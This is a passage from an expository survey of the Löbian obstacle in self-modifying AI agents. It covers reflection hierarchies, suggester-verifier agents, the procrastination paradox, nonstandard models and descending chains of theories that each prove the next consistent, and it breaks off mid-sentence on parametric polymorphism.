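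T does prove the second line for an act if it already proves that the act achieves G. But then the agent could perform the act itself, without a better successor to find it. A parent generally can't check all its successor's acts in advance, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor's acts in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle. So the parent needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be acceptable. For some goals, the consistency of S is enough for such an argument, but T can't prove Con(T) either.

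Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a partial solution that uses a sequence of ever stronger theories. The first theory, T₀, can be ZFC, and each later theory Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ with the reflection schema for Tₙ added. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a kind of very large set.

An agent that reasons in T₇ can prove that the conclusions of a successor using T₆ are true. That successor can do the same for one using T₅, and so on down to T₀. After these seven rewrites, the agent can't use this argument again. Each rewrite also loses some theorems, such as Con(T₆), which T₇ proves but T₆ doesn't.

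Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows more rewrites, but still only a fixed number. An agent could also start with a theory that combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It could then approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n it likes, but once it has chosen n, only n further rewrites remain. Some infinite chains of theories avoid this limit, but they cover only certain kinds of sentence.

### The suggester-verifier agent

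Proving that an act achieves a goal is hard in an uncertain world. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a second version of the problem in which the agent only has to compare expected utilities. The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default act for each observation, and a suggester, which is a clever component that the designers don't fully trust.

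After an observation, the suggester can propose an act along with a proof from T that the act's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback act's. The agent checks the proof and performs the proposed act if the proof is valid, or the fallback act if it isn't. If everything T proves is true, the agent always does at least as well in expectation as its fallback policy. The designers might choose "do nothing" as the fallback, since it is unlikely to destroy the world, and rely on the suggester to find something useful.

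Now suppose the proposed act installs a successor of the same design, with its own fallback policy, its own suggester and a theory S. The agent needs a proof in T that installing this successor is at least as good as the present fallback act. Fallenstein and Soares derive this from three claims:

- The expected utility of installing the successor is the average, over its possible next observations, of the expected utility of what it would then do. The average includes a term for the chance that the successor stops working as designed.
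- If the agent installed the successor and it then used only its fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the present fallback act.
- The successor will do at least as well as its own fallback policy.

The first two claims are assumptions about the environment and the new fallback policy. The third should follow from the design. The successor either performs its fallback act or has found a proof from S that another act is at least as good. The first case needs no further argument, but in the second the agent has to conclude that what S proves is true.

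If S and T are the same theory, Löb's theorem applies again. If T proved the required instances of the reflection schema, it would also prove that every possible act is at least as good as the successor's fallback act. So if S and T are both ZFC, which is presumably consistent, the agent can't complete the proof, even when the rewrite is obviously safe. If the agent uses T₇ and its successor uses T₆, the proof succeeds, but the index again drops with each successor.

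Fallenstein and Soares show that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty. They describe it as roughly a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to become another suggester-verifier agent, and so on. Leaving the code alone counts as a rewrite into an identical machine. A Gödel machine that uses T can't prove in T that T is consistent, so this kind of argument would let it approve only new machines with weaker theories.

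The machine also can't prove by this route that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving its code alone. Such a proof must compare the rewrite with how well the machine would do without it, and the machine can't rule out that T is inconsistent. If T were inconsistent, the machine could accept any rewrite, and by luck that might be the best one possible.

### Does the obstacle matter for agents that don't rely on proofs?

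These models assume that agents act only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares, who helped develop the models, call this assumption unrealistic. MIRI also considered it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs, but thought proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein said that one reason to study the model anyway is that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Tarski's theorem on truth and Turing's on which programs stop. Similar arguments affect simple ways of reasoning with probabilities, so Fallenstein doubted that the problem would disappear when agents stopped relying on proofs.

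The other reason is the number of rewrites. Suppose an agent will rewrite itself a billion times, and we want a 99% chance that its goals survive them all. A risk of one in 100 billion per rewrite is low enough. At a risk of one in a million per rewrite, with independent errors, at least one error would be almost certain. Fallenstein argued that machine-checked proofs are the only known way to reach such high confidence about situations nobody can test in advance. On this view, an agent would use proofs for its own code and probabilities for most other things, including the chance of a hardware fault.

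Fallenstein and Soares also give an argument that doesn't depend on formal proofs. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent can wait. It is in the same situation at every later step, so it never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox and report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle, runs into almost the same problem.

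This is good evidence that giving an agent unlimited trust in its successors is dangerous, whether or not the agent uses proofs. It is weaker evidence that realistic agents will have trouble justifying safe changes to themselves, because they may find other grounds for trust.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, raised this kind of objection in an October 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky and others. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt didn't agree that researchers generally regard reflection as an important problem in AI, and questioned why Yudkowsky seemed to prefer theorem proving to statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees for cases like those tested, but not for a system whose circumstances change. An agent that has passed 10,000 simulated trials is in a new situation when it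 first acts in the real world, and a single bad rewrite could permanently change its goals.

Steinhardt had also suggested using martingales, which come from probability theory and can bound the total chance of failure over a very long series of steps. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein agreed that this would allow somewhat larger risks at certain steps, but said most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

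An agent can also approve some changes without trusting its successor in general. For example, if it proves that a new sorting routine returns the same list as the old one for every input, it can often show directly that the rewrite doesn't change which actions it chooses. The Löbian obstacle doesn't affect this proof, because the proof is about the code, not about whether the successor's conclusions are true. But the agent must be able to work out what the changed code does, so the method is less useful for a successor meant to discover things the agent can't.

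A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an online post about the problem, objected that real provers sometimes make mistakes, and that even a tiny chance of error would seem to defeat both the Löbian argument and the post's proposed solution. The reply was that a real reasoner would indeed have to use probabilities, but that nobody yet had a good account of how to assign them to logical statements. The objection does show that the theorem doesn't transfer directly to unreliable provers, since D1 to D3 describe a prover that never makes a mistake.

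Ahrenbach shows that the obstacle also arises in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers and game theorists use to model rational agents. Although these logics aren't about formal proofs, many of them assume that agents believe every theorem of the logic, believe whatever follows from their beliefs, and, when they believe something, believe that they believe it. These assumptions correspond to the derivability conditions. If an agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, such as "if I believe this sentence, then φ", Löb's theorem applies to belief.

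The most common logic of belief adds the assumption that agents never believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach derives a contradiction from this in a few steps:

1. The agent doesn't believe 0 = 0′, by assumption.
2. So if the agent believes 0 = 0′, then 0 = 0′, because the "if" part is false.
3. This is a theorem of the logic, so the agent believes it.
4. By Löb's theorem for belief, the agent believes 0 = 0′.

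The last line contradicts the first. Ahrenbach concludes that these logics can't describe agents that reason about their own beliefs, and proposes two weaker sets of axioms that avoid the problem. The obstacle therefore requires idealised reasoning but not formal proof. People and trained AI systems don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands.

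Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, rejects a different assumption, that agents need to reason about infinite sets. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and Hibbard proposes a consistent and complete logical theory for agents in such a universe. Gödel's theorems don't rule this out, because a program could in principle settle any question about a finite structure by checking every case. But an agent inside the universe can't check all of the universe's possible states, so in practice it would still need general arguments about successors, and would still have to work out which general principles it can justify.

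A later post, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, accepts Löb's theorem but denies that it creates an obstacle. Any agent that acts on proofs from a logic L already assumes that what L proves is true of its environment, even though L can't prove this. The same assumption covers proofs in L that come from another agent. So the agent can act on proofs that a faster subordinate finds, without proving that L is sound.

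A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* replied that the agent's real theory is L plus the assumption that L is sound. Such an agent can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that also assume L is sound, so it still can't trust itself. The post's author answered that the subordinate's beliefs don't matter as long as its proofs in L are valid.

That answer works for a subordinate that only supplies proofs, but a successor also has to decide whether to approve the next successor. If it decides the way its parent does, it assumes that L is sound, and the parent has to trust conclusions drawn from that assumption too. A designer could instead program the agent to accept any successor that acts only on valid proofs from L. The agent could then approve copies of itself indefinitely, but it would be relying on the designer's judgement that L is sound, and it could not use the rule to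 assess a successor with a stronger logic.

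## What a consistent successor can still get wrong

If the agent has proved in T that S has a model, then everything S proves is true in that model. But the successor will act in the real world, where the same conclusions may be false. Consistency does guarantee that some kinds of conclusions are true, so how useful the proof is depends on the successor's goal.

### Goals of the form "this never happens"

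If S contains basic arithmetic and is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true. Suppose S proves that every number passes some mechanical check, but 5,000 fails it. Running the check on 5,000 takes finitely many steps, and basic arithmetic is enough to turn those steps into a proof, so S proves that 5,000 fails. S also proves that 5,000 passes, because it proves that every number does, so S is inconsistent. The same argument works for any other number that fails.

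Conversely, a Π1-sound theory, meaning one that proves only true Π1 sentences, must be consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 0′, which is a false Π1 sentence (its check ignores the number it is given and compares 0 with 1). Consistency and Π1-soundness are therefore equivalent for theories that contain basic arithmetic.

Hilbert's school relied on this result. *Hilbert's Program Revisited* (Raatikainen, 2003) quotes Bernays's 1930 remark that showing that a sentence of this elementary kind can't be refuted amounts to showing that it is true. The paper also cites a theorem by Kreisel that if S proves a Π1 sentence, then a weak theory of arithmetic with the added axiom Con(S) proves it too. So if the agent can prove Con(S) in T, its own axioms already imply every Π1 sentence that S proves, though the successor may find the proofs much faster.

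The guarantee depends on the ordinary definition of proof. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a kind of provability that counts a proof only if no proof of the statement's negation has a smaller code number. Under this definition, one can easily prove that a theory never proves 0 = 0′, because 0 ≠ 0′ has a very short proof. Michael Detlefsen suggested that Hilbert's followers could have used such definitions to avoid Gödel's second theorem. Raatikainen replies that every theory without an explicit contradiction among its axioms passes this test, including systems by Frege, Church and others that turned out to be inconsistent. An agent that used Rosser's definition could therefore approve a successor with inconsistent axioms.

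*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) applies the result about Π1 sentences to the goal "do not destroy the world". This goal is a Π1 sentence if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before any given time.

The greenhouse agent's goal G, that the plants never freeze, works the same way. Suppose a program takes an act b and a number t, and calculates the temperature in the greenhouse t minutes after the agent performs b. Then "b achieves G" means that for every t, the calculated temperature is above freezing. If S proves this but the calculated temperature at minute 5,000 is below freezing, S also proves the result of that calculation, so S is inconsistent. So if S is consistent and proves that b achieves G, the calculated temperature never drops below freezing.

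This justifies the step that the greenhouse agent couldn't justify before, from "S proves that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". An agent that can prove Con(S) in T can prove this implication without the full reflection schema. If the agent can prove only that Con(T) implies Con(S), it can't complete the argument in T, but a designer who is confident that T is consistent can still complete it.

The guarantee covers only the temperatures that the designer's program calculates. If the program leaves out a broken window, the plants may freeze even though everything S proved about the program is true.

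### Goals of the form "this eventually happens"

Let S be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", meaning that some number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, calls this a "self-hating theory". If PA is consistent, so is S, because if S were inconsistent, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. S then has a model by the completeness theorem.

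S even proves its own inconsistency, as Yan Sheng points out on a mathematics blog. PA can prove that every proof from PA is also a proof from S, so S can derive its own inconsistency from its axiom that PA is inconsistent.

Suppose a program searches the proofs from PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but S proves that it halts. Running the program can't expose the error, because after a trillion steps without a contradiction, S still implies that one will come later. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* makes the same point about false claims that a proof exists, which we can't rule out however long we search.

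Suppose the greenhouse successor reasons in this S, and its goal is for the heater to come on eventually. It could wire the heater to come on when the program halts, and S proves that this would achieve the goal. If the successor finds this proof first, it does the wiring, and the heater stays off forever. S also proves that flipping the switch would work, but a successor that accepts any proven plan has no reason to prefer the switch.

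If the successor doesn't mind waiting, it would also trade the whole greenhouse for a ticket that pays a larger sum when the program halts. The result resembles the procrastination paradox, but here the cause is a false axiom.

The same successor would be reliable about claims with a deadline. If the heater has to come on within an hour, S can reproduce that hour of computation and prove that the wiring plan fails. S would also be reliable when it proves that the plants never freeze, because it is consistent and all its Π1 theorems are therefore true.

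### The number that codes the missing proof

In any model of S, some element X satisfies the formula "X codes a proof of a contradiction from PA". If PA is consistent, no ordinary number satisfies it, so X is nonstandard. Aaronson explains this with an imaginary conversation in which someone asks the axioms whether X is greater than 10^500,000. It is, because we could check every number up to that one and find that none codes such a proof. The same argument works for every ordinary number, so X is greater than all of them.

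*Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* shows where such elements must lie. X has a number after it and one before it, since 0 is the only number without a predecessor. So X belongs to a chain that is infinite in both directions: …, X − 1, X, X + 1, …. X + X is too far from X to be in the same chain, so it belongs to a higher one. Half of X, rounded down if necessary, belongs to a lower one. There is a chain between any two others, so a nonstandard model contains infinitely many chains above the ordinary numbers.

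X can code a proof of a contradiction even though PA is consistent. Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, explains this by looking at the axioms the "proof" uses. For each finite set of its axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent, and what PA proves is true in the model. So the axioms in this "proof" can't be an ordinary finite list of real ones.

Some entry on the list must therefore be nonstandard. If every entry were an ordinary number, there would be a largest one, n, and a list without repetitions would have at most n + 1 entries, making it an ordinary finite list after all. The nonstandard entry satisfies the formula "x codes an axiom of PA" in the model, but it doesn't code an actual axiom, because what it codes would be infinitely long if written out and so isn't a formula. The contradiction in the model depends on at least one entry that isn't an axiom of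 PA.

A consistent S never proves that a program runs forever if the program actually halts. If the program halts at step 97, for example, S can prove that it halts by following its steps, so proving that it runs forever would make S inconsistent. But S can prove that a program halts when it doesn't, because the halting step in a model of S may be a nonstandard number. Second-order induction would exclude nonstandard numbers, as *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* notes, but then consistency would no longer guarantee a model.

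### Goals that recur or last forever

For goals of the form "this eventually happens", the successor needs a 1-consistent theory, meaning one whose Σ1 theorems ("some number passes this mechanical check") are all true. Kripke (2021) writes in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that Hilbert's school believed that in any proof about numbers, one could replace each term standing for "a number such that …" with a particular number, making every line true. This would show that the theory is 1-consistent as well as consistent. Kripke shows that a contradiction follows if the theory can prove this result about itself.

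1-consistency is also enough for goals that require something to happen again and again. Suppose S proves that for every minute there is a later one in which the plants get water. Then S proves that they get water at some minute after minute 10. This is a Σ1 sentence, so it is true if S is 1-consistent. The same argument works for every other minute, so the plants get water infinitely often.

A goal that something be true from some point on requires more. Suppose a program goes through PA's Σ1 theorems one by one. For each, it searches for a number that makes the theorem true and flashes a light when it finds one. PA's Σ1 theorems are all true, so the light keeps flashing forever.

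Let S be PA plus the false axiom "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence". S proves that the program gets stuck on such a sentence, so the light eventually stops flashing for good. Yet S is 1-consistent if PA is, by a version of Gödel's second theorem for 1-consistency. A successor that used S and had the goal of stopping the light permanently would conclude that it needed to do nothing.

### Reading "better" backwards

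These properties are about numbers and programs. They don't determine what "better" means, and a model may interpret that word in any way that makes the axioms true.

The integers satisfy all three axioms of V1 if "better" means "greater". They also satisfy the axioms if "better" means "less", since no integer is less than itself, "less than" is transitive, and for every integer there is a smaller one.

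Suppose the integer n stands for the outcome in which the greenhouse makes a profit of n dollars, with negative numbers for losses. The successor could then prefer larger profits on one reading and larger losses on the other. V1 has a model either way, so the agent can't determine which ordering its successor will pursue just by proving that V1 has a model.

A designer might add the names "gain" for a profit of 10 dollars and "loss" for a loss of 10 dollars, along with the axiom "gain ≻ loss", which says that the first is better than the second. The axiom excludes the reversed ordering when the names refer to those outcomes, but the reversed ordering satisfies it in a model where "gain" refers to the loss and "loss" to the profit. In general, if we rearrange the elements of any model and move its names and relations along with them, the same sentences stay true.

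### Löwenheim–Skolem and Putnam's argument

First-order axioms with an infinite model can't determine how many things there are. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim proved that a first-order sentence with a model has a model that is either finite or has elements we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on. Thoralf Skolem extended this to lists of axioms in 1922. The upward version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem shows that axioms with an infinite model also have models of every larger infinite size.

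Compactness explains why such large models exist. Given an infinite set A of any size, we can add to the theory a name for each member of A and axioms saying that different names refer to different things. The original infinite model can satisfy any finite set of these axioms, so by compactness the enlarged theory has a model with at least as many elements as A.

ZFC proves that some sets are uncountable, meaning that their members cannot all be put in a list numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Yet if ZFC is consistent, it has a countable model. Logicians call this Skolem's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* explains that "uncountable" means something different in the model. The formula for "uncountable" means that no such list exists, but in the model this covers only lists that are elements of the model, so a complete list may exist outside it.

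Some notions do survive the change of model, such as "is empty" and "has seventeen members". "Uncountable" doesn't, and neither does "better" in V1.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam drew a much more general conclusion. Imagine an ideal theory that passes every observational and theoretical test and says that there are infinitely many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the argument in steps:

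1. The theory is consistent, so by the completeness theorem it has a model.
2. If the world contains infinitely many things, then by Löwenheim–Skolem the theory has a model with exactly as many elements as there are things in the world.
3. We can pair each element of this model with a thing in the world and carry the relations across. The theory is then true of the world under the resulting interpretation of its words.
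4. This interpretation meets every test we could impose, so there is no reason to call it the wrong one. An ideal theory therefore can't be false.

Putnam also gave a version that keeps the sentences and changes only what their words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) describes how to reinterpret "cat" and "mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If we also choose suitable referents for every other possible situation, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same situations as before.

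The main reply is Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Lewis agrees that if an interpretation only has to make our total theory true, then almost any theory is true of almost any world, and he concludes that there must be some further requirement. One candidate is that our words refer to things that stand in the right causal relation to our use of them. Lewis instead prefers the requirement that words refer, as far as possible, to natural classes, such as silver objects, rather than arbitrary collections.

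Putnam answered that any such requirement is "just more theory". We could add a sentence stating the requirement to our total theory, then reinterpret that sentence along with the rest. Lewis replied that this confuses meeting the requirement with making the sentence that states it true. The requirement is that "cat", for example, actually refer to things with the right causal connection to our use of the word. An interpretation that makes the sentence "our words have the right causal connections" true may still fail to meet it.

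Michael Resnik supported this reply with Tarski's theorem on truth. A theory with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, so it can't state some conditions on an interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers seem to think Lewis and Resnik are right, although whether newer versions of Putnam's argument avoid their objections remains open. Putnam also rejected the argument in 2015, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

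Putnam's application of the argument to set theory also faces a technical objection. Timothy Bays pointed out that the theorem Putnam used implies that ZFC is consistent, so ZFC can't prove the theorem. Tim Button answered that some versions of the argument need only the weaker claim that if ZFC is consistent, it has a countable model, and even very weak theories can prove that claim.

Both sides of this debate accept that a consistent theory is easy to make true if we may choose what its words mean, so an agent checking its successor doesn't need to settle it. If S has an infinite model and there are infinitely many actual outcomes, then some interpretation of "better" and S's other words makes S true of those outcomes, however bad S's values are.

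As Lewis's distinction suggests, the designer has to check the successor's code and sensors as well as its axioms. Adding the axiom "'better' means what the designer intended" to S would not help, since that sentence also has unintended models. The successor's behavior depends on how its code uses ≻ to select acts and on how its sensors connect names to outcomes. If someone reversed the sign on the greenhouse's profit meter, the successor could start pursuing losses without any change to its axioms or their models.

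### What each kind of goal requires

The table assumes that the environment is computable and that S contains basic arithmetic and describes the environment correctly. The last row also depends on what the value axioms mean.

| Goal | Example | What S needs |
|---|---|---|
| By a deadline | The heater comes on within an hour | Consistency |
| Never | The plants never freeze | Consistency |
| Eventually | The heater comes on at some point | 1-consistency |
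| Again and again | The plants get water infinitely often | 1-consistency |
| Permanently, from some point on | The light eventually stops flashing for good | Every theorem of this form is true, which 1-consistency doesn't guarantee |
| Any goal statable in arithmetic | Any combination of the above | Soundness |
| The best outcome | The greenhouse does as well as possible | Value axioms that are true when "better" means what the designer intends, and true conclusions about what each act leads to |

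## Endless chains of successors that each certify the next

A finite tower of ever stronger theories allows only a fixed number of rewrites, so an agent with no limit on its rewrites needs a tower that goes down forever.

An endless chain of successors needs infinitely many different theories. If it reused a theory, the theories would certify each other in a circle. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that Gödel's second theorem rules out any such circle, however many theories it contains. A parent and its successor can't certify each other for the same reason. From here on the numbers count forward, so agent 0 reasons in T₀, its successor, agent 1, reasons in T₁, and so on.

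### The naive chain

In the simplest attempt, each theory Tₙ is PA plus the full reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁, which consists of the sentences "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ".

This definition is circular, because T₀ depends on T₁, which depends on T₂, and so on. It still works, thanks to the kind of self-reference used in Löb's theorem. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon (2013) wrote up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one chain fits a definition like this, if theories with the same theorems count as the same theory.

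That chain is useless because every Tₙ in it is inconsistent. A chain of inconsistent theories fits the definition because Tₙ₊₁ proves every φ, so the schema makes Tₙ prove every φ too. Only one chain fits the definition, so it must be this one.

A direct proof shows what goes wrong. Let I be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves I.

1. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves I.
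2. In particular, every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. But every Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), by the reflection schema.
4. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, and I is true.

PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem, PA proves I. Everything PA proves is true, so I is true.

The argument relies only on the fact that PA can prove, for all n at once, that Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). It therefore still applies if we replace the reflection schema with the weaker axiom Con(Tₙ₊₁).

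### Trust with a condition attached

Marcello Herreshoff found a way around the collapse, which appears in the paper on tiling agents with Yudkowsky. It makes each theory's trust depend on a condition. Tₙ is now PA plus, for every φ, the axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction from ZF, then if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, φ.

Suppose ZF is consistent. PA can prove of any particular number, such as 5,000, that it doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. So T₅₀₀₀ proves that the condition holds for 5,000, and it trusts T₅₀₀₁ completely. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would prove Con(ZF), so the argument against the naive chain no longer works.

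To show that T₀ is consistent, we reason in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let m be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The condition fails for m, so the extra axioms of Tₘ are trivially true, and Tₘ proves only what PA does. Tₘ₋₁ is then PA plus reflection for PA, Tₘ₋₂ is PA plus reflection for that theory, and so on back to T₀. All of these theories are true in the standard model, so T₀ is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

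If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could check the contradiction, so it would prove its own consistency and would itself be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. Since T₀ proves Con(T₁), and the Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are true, T₁ is also consistent. The same argument shows that T₂ and every later theory are consistent.

Visser had built such a chain 25 years earlier, in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), and contrasted it with the more familiar ascending hierarchies. Someone who accepts PA can then accept reflection for PA, then reflection for the resulting theory, with each step resting on the one before. Visser wrote that descending hierarchies "rest on presumption". T₀ includes the assumption that T₁ is trustworthy, T₁ includes the same assumption about T₂, and no theory in the chain supplies a foundation. In Łełyk and Walsh's version of Visser's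 proof, the condition is that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF.

### The heater that nobody switches on

Herreshoff's theories are consistent, but they prove falsehoods. A formal version of the procrastination paradox shows why. Yudkowsky described it in a note from a December 2013 workshop, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

Suppose a chain of greenhouse agents has the goal of switching the heater on at some point. Let Hₙ be the sentence "agent n or some later agent switches the heater on". At step n, agent n searches the proofs from Tₙ, up to a generous length limit that may grow with n, for a proof of Hₙ₊₁. If it finds one, it leaves the decision to agent n + 1. Otherwise, it switches the heater on.

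Agent n can reason in Tₙ as follows:

1. Agent n + 1 will either switch the heater on or find a proof of Hₙ₊₂ from Tₙ₊₁.
2. If it switches the heater on, Hₙ₊₁ is true.
3. If it finds the proof, then Hₙ₊₂ is true, because what Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So Hₙ₊₁ is true as well.

This is a fairly short proof of Hₙ₊₁ from Tₙ, since its only calculation is the check that n doesn't code a contradiction. Agent n finds it and does nothing. Every other agent does the same, so the heater never comes on, although every theory in the chain proves that it will. Hₙ₊₁ is therefore a false Σ1 sentence that Tₙ proves, so these theories aren't even 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh note that Visser's theories aren't either.

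Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein proved that if a program can list an endless chain of theories that contain PA, and each theory proves the full reflection schema for the next, then none of them is true in the standard model. Any models they have are nonstandard.

The paradox depends on the lack of a deadline. If the heater has to come on by step 100, agent 100 can't pass the task on, and a consistent theory proves nothing false about what happens by then. The paradox also disappears if the agents value an early start enough to prefer acting now. But even in a world that ends after a billion steps, all the agents will leave the heater off if they don't take the end into account.

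### A chain of true theories

Christiano and Fallenstein avoided the false theorems by asking for less trust. In their chain, Tₙ is PA plus one axiom:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, then Con(Tₙ₊₁).

Assuming that ZFC is consistent, Fallenstein shows that the chain never breaks and that all its theories are true:

- Each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). PA can check that the number n doesn't code a contradiction, and the axiom then gives Con(Tₙ₊₁).
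- T₀ is consistent. We reason in ZFC and suppose that m is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. Then Tₘ has the same theorems as PA, Tₘ₋₁ the same as PA + Con(PA), Tₘ₋₂ the same as PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent. So if T₀ were really inconsistent, ZFC would prove both that T₀ is inconsistent and that ZFC is therefore consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.
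- Every later theory is consistent. If Tₙ₊₁ contained a contradiction, Tₙ could verify it. But Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so Tₙ would be inconsistent too, and so would every theory back to T₀.
- Every Tₙ is sound. Its only axiom beyond those of PA is true, because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Such a chain is the closest an agent can come to passing the check forever. Since Tₙ contains PA and proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), the arithmetised completeness theorem lets Tₙ define a model of Tₙ₊₁. Each agent can therefore verify that its successor's axioms have a model.

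The chain can also include value axioms. Suppose we add V1 to every theory, with numbers standing for outcomes. Reading "better" as "greater" translates each enlarged theory back into the original one, so PA proves that the enlarged Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if the original Tₙ₊₁ is. Each enlarged theory therefore proves that the next is consistent.

However, the certificates don't guarantee that successors keep the same values. We could also add the axiom 1 ≻ 0 to the even-numbered theories and 0 ≻ 1 to the odd-numbered ones. Every theory would still prove the next one consistent, but each agent would reverse its predecessor's preference between these two outcomes.

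If the agents' goal is that the plants never freeze, they need only consistency to trust each other, so each can approve the next. The heater agents no longer procrastinate forever, because Tₙ doesn't assume that Tₙ₊₁ is right about Σ1 sentences, and step 3 of their argument fails without that assumption. Every Tₙ is sound, so if an agent proves that a later agent will switch the heater on, a later agent will do so.

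### What each rewrite costs

Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ does, because the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is a Π1 sentence and Tₙ proves that every Π1 theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true. Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ can't prove. Each successor is therefore strictly weaker than the theory before it, and T₀ is the strongest theory in the chain.

The loss is limited. Logicians often measure a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which reflects the length of the orderings it can prove have no infinite descending sequence. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, and no sequence of them can decrease forever. Fallenstein concludes that all the theories in the chain have the same ordinal from some point on, and conjectures that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

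A designer who keeps T₀ because it proves everything the other theories do gives up certification, since T₀ can't certify a successor that uses T₀. Always insisting on the stronger theory would also rule out T₀ itself, because T₀ + Con(T₀) is stronger.

The assumption that ZFC is consistent matters less than it seems to. If ZFC is inconsistent, there is a first number m that codes a contradiction. T₀ is then PA with m layers of consistency statements, which is still sound, and every agent before number m can certify its successor as planned. If the codes are as large as those built from powers of primes, m is large enough that the first billion rewrites work whether or not ZFC is consistent.

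Fallenstein also gives a version that replaces ZFC in the condition with T₀ itself. The theories in this version are consistent if every theory in the sequence PA, PA + Con(PA), and so on is consistent, which anyone who thinks PA is sound should accept.

A finite tower with a billion layers of consistency statements would work just as well for a billion rewrites, though, so the endless chain is an improvement only if nobody can set a limit on the number of rewrites in advance.

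### Why PA cannot prove that the whole chain works

For each particular n, PA can prove that Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), but it can't prove the general statement that this holds for every n. The naive chain's theories are inconsistent because PA can prove that general statement about them, and the argument uses no other fact about the chain. If PA could prove the same statement about Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, those theories would be inconsistent too.

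The agents can't prove it either. Suppose T₀ proved that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). The argument would continue in T₀:

1. If some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, let m be the smallest. Then Tₘ has the same theorems as PA, so PA proves Con(Tₘ₊₁).
2. Tₘ₊₁ contains PA, so PA also proves Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent.
3. But T₀ proves that PA is consistent, since it proves Con(T₁). So no number codes a contradiction in ZFC, and ZFC is consistent.
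4. If ZFC is consistent, so is T₀, by an argument that PA can carry out.

T₀ would then prove its own consistency, which it can't. The later theories prove less than T₀, so they can't prove the general statement either. An agent can certify its successor and any particular later agent, but it can't rule out that the chain breaks somewhere. A designer who accepts that ZFC is consistent can see that the chain never breaks.

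Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless chain of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that one can, even when the theories are sound extensions of PA. As Łełyk and Walsh state it, the theorem also rules out any such chain for which PA can prove that each theory proves the next consistent. Smoryński's 1985 book on self-reference records the result.

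### One theory with a countdown

The paper on tiling agents also describes parametric polymorphism, an approach by Fallenstein in which every agent uses the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works unchanged whatever type of data it is given.

A simple version adds to PA a name κ ("kappa") for an unspecified number. The resulting theory P also has, for every formula φ, the axiom:

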